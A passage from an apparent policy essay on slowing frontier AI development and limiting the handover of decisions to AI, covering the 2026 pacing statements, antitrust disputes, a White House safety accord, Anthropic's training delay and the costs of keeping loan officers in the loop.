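They also want to measure the problem. Governments could track the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how complicated legislation has become for human readers. Measurement alone would not change an owner's costs or a rival's behaviour, but without it nobody would know when a tax had become too low or a required review had become a formality.

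Another group of proposals would make people more effective instead of holding machines back. Democracies could reach decisions faster, laws could require AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates could represent people's interests faster than people could themselves. Delegates could make it easier for people to take part, while most other checks make it harder. But using them would also hand more decisions to machines. A citizen who could not follow what the delegate agreed to would have only formal control of it, like Wiener's Roman master with his clever slave.

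Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. They say that such limits will often sacrifice value, that the incentive to evade them grows with the value sacrificed, and that they work much less well if some countries refuse to adopt them. They also admit that nobody yet has a convincing picture of how people could keep real influence alongside very capable AI in the long run.

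### Competitors who try to slow down together

AI developers' recent attempt to restrain their own race is the best current test of whether competitors can agree. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might accelerate development beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and it asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it.

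On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that others could verify its promises. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei said some forms of agreement between companies were "legally challenging" and needed government support.

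The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. Within a week, on 18 September, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued them in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that rivals who agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" harm consumers by giving them less for their subscriptions. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. Their lawyer said that leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-seeking companies could kill everyone.

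American courts are hostile to the argument that competition itself is dangerous when it is used as an antitrust defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a professional society that forbade its engineers to compete on price, on the grounds that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe work. The Court refused to consider this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The companies' argument for slowing down is similar, and so is the argument that competition makes firms drop their human reviewers. Judges may find both convincing and still say that only a legislature can act on them.

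Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Several senators had already tried to put an exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Law360 reported that the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). It also reported that by October companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request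 a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks.

The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies from newcomers whether or not it made anyone safer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Another expert thought the developers' record showed the need for regulation in advance, not cooperation.

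Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks existing law allows more coordination than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Companies can probably share safety research and test methods with little legal risk. A promise to delay products would relieve the competitive pressure, but it carries much more legal risk.

The government eventually provided a framework. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the companies and the administration set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside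 auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

These deadlines don't limit how fast anyone may go, but they could still help with a later agreement, because companies are more likely to keep a promise if each can see that the others are keeping it. Without credible auditors, a company that slowed down would have to take its rivals' word that they had slowed down too.

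### Six weeks alone

Anthropic also slowed down without waiting for an agreement. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that it was also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work such as alignment. Anthropic had been a listed company for eleven days at the time of the announcement. Its shareholders can't easily overrule the decision because its founders and a trust control most of the votes.

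*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up half of it.

The benefit to everyone else looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought the model behind this estimate slightly understated the effect. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

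Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research into more capable ones, and this promise may matter more. Amodei suggested that a law might require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table compares its results with Lifland's medians, which assume that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress.

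| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60–90 for the first two estimates) | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

The delay can be longer than the waiting period because the wait restarts with each new AI model. It isn't much longer, though, because researchers keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from versions of one model of a process nobody has observed, so their agreement is weak evidence. They do suggest that neither proposal would by itself provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

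Critics wanted a much bigger slowdown than Amodei offered. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland supports much of Amodei's plan but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause now and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

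Amodei thinks competition can also encourage restraint. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, but this kind of pressure is plausible where skilled people are scarce and care how their employer behaves. It would help less with lending, because few borrowers choose a bank for the way it reviews other people's applications.

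Anthropic has shown that a developer can act alone, but the developers' record so far suggests that a company that does so loses far more time than the world gains. It is still unclear whether joint action will fail. In five months it has produced a lawsuit, a voluntary accord and a set of dates, but no shared limit on speed.

### Slowing development and limiting the handover

A limit on AI development would not by itself stop the handover of decisions. If developers stopped improving their models tomorrow, banks and hospitals could still spend years handing decisions to existing models, many of which anyone can download. In the loan example, a pause would hold the software's error rate near 6%, a rate at which it is already cheaper than a person. But a pause would give legislatures time to choose which decisions to reserve for people before the saving became much larger.

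Limiting the handover involves far more parties than limiting the training of leading models. Six companies signed the White House accord, whereas every employer, bank and public office chooses for itself which decisions to give to machines. A handover is also harder to inspect. Training a leading model takes a very large data centre, which an inspector can see, but a handover can happen without any visible change if an officer still signs every application but stops reading them.

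If banks agreed among themselves to keep their loan officers, antitrust law would treat this at least as severely as an agreement among AI developers. The banks' agreement would look like a cartel that keeps costs and interest rates high, and in part it would be one. Legislators can impose the same rule on all banks without that problem, and they can choose which kinds of decisions it covers. A general slowdown in AI development can't be selective in that way, so it would delay cancer tests as well as weapons.

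The two kinds of limit overlap inside the AI companies. Anthropic's 14-day wait briefly bans handing research to a new machine, and Lifland estimates that it delays progress more than the six weeks without training would. This kind of limit may also be easier to verify than most, because it would apply to a few companies with embedded evaluators.

States have made at least one agreement about a decision instead of a technology. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provides no way to verify compliance. But neither side gains by breaking it unless it expects the other to do so, as in the case of the two peaceful states, and the decision is so rare that keeping a person in charge of it costs almost nothing. In an ordinary war, a side gains by automating its targeting decisions whatever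 it expects the other to do, and those decisions are so frequent that keeping people in charge of them is expensive.

### The price of restraint

Any effective check on the handover makes some decisions more expensive or worse. Barnett and colleagues emphasize this most. They expect full automation to bring cures that would lengthen billions of lives, so they count every year of delay as a loss. Amodei, who wants to slow down, says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

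In the loan example, the 100 banks handle 20 million applications a year between them. Once the software's error rate had fallen to 3%, a law that returned every decision to loan officers would cause 400,000 more wrong decisions a year and raise the cost to borrowers. Some people would get loans they could not repay, and others who could have repaid would be refused. Women whose cancers would go unnoticed without AI would have a good reason to oppose a similar law for breast screening.

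When a society limits the handover of decisions to machines, the people who lose by it can often say what they lost, while the benefit is that the society keeps an ability it may never need. That makes the limits hard to defend in an election, which is a reason to look for limits that cause smaller losses.

A law could keep a small part of each decision function in human hands, for example by making every bank send a random 5% of its applications to officers. At the later error rates, this would cost a bank about $495,000 a year and cause 200 more wrong decisions, compared with $9.9 million and 4,000 if officers decided every application. Some of those wrong decisions would harm the applicants assigned to officers, so the law would have to provide them with compensation or let them ask for the software's assessment as well.

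Each bank would need two or three officers, so the 100 banks together would keep about 250 people practised in making these decisions. If each could train four newcomers a year, the industry could fill its 5,000 posts in less than five years, half the time in the earlier example. The banks could also use the random sample to compare the software with people every year. Because every bank would have to follow the rule, none would lose business to the others, though a foreign lender could still undercut them all. Machines would still make 95% of the decisions. The rule would preserve people's ability to take those decisions back, but it would not settle whether they should.
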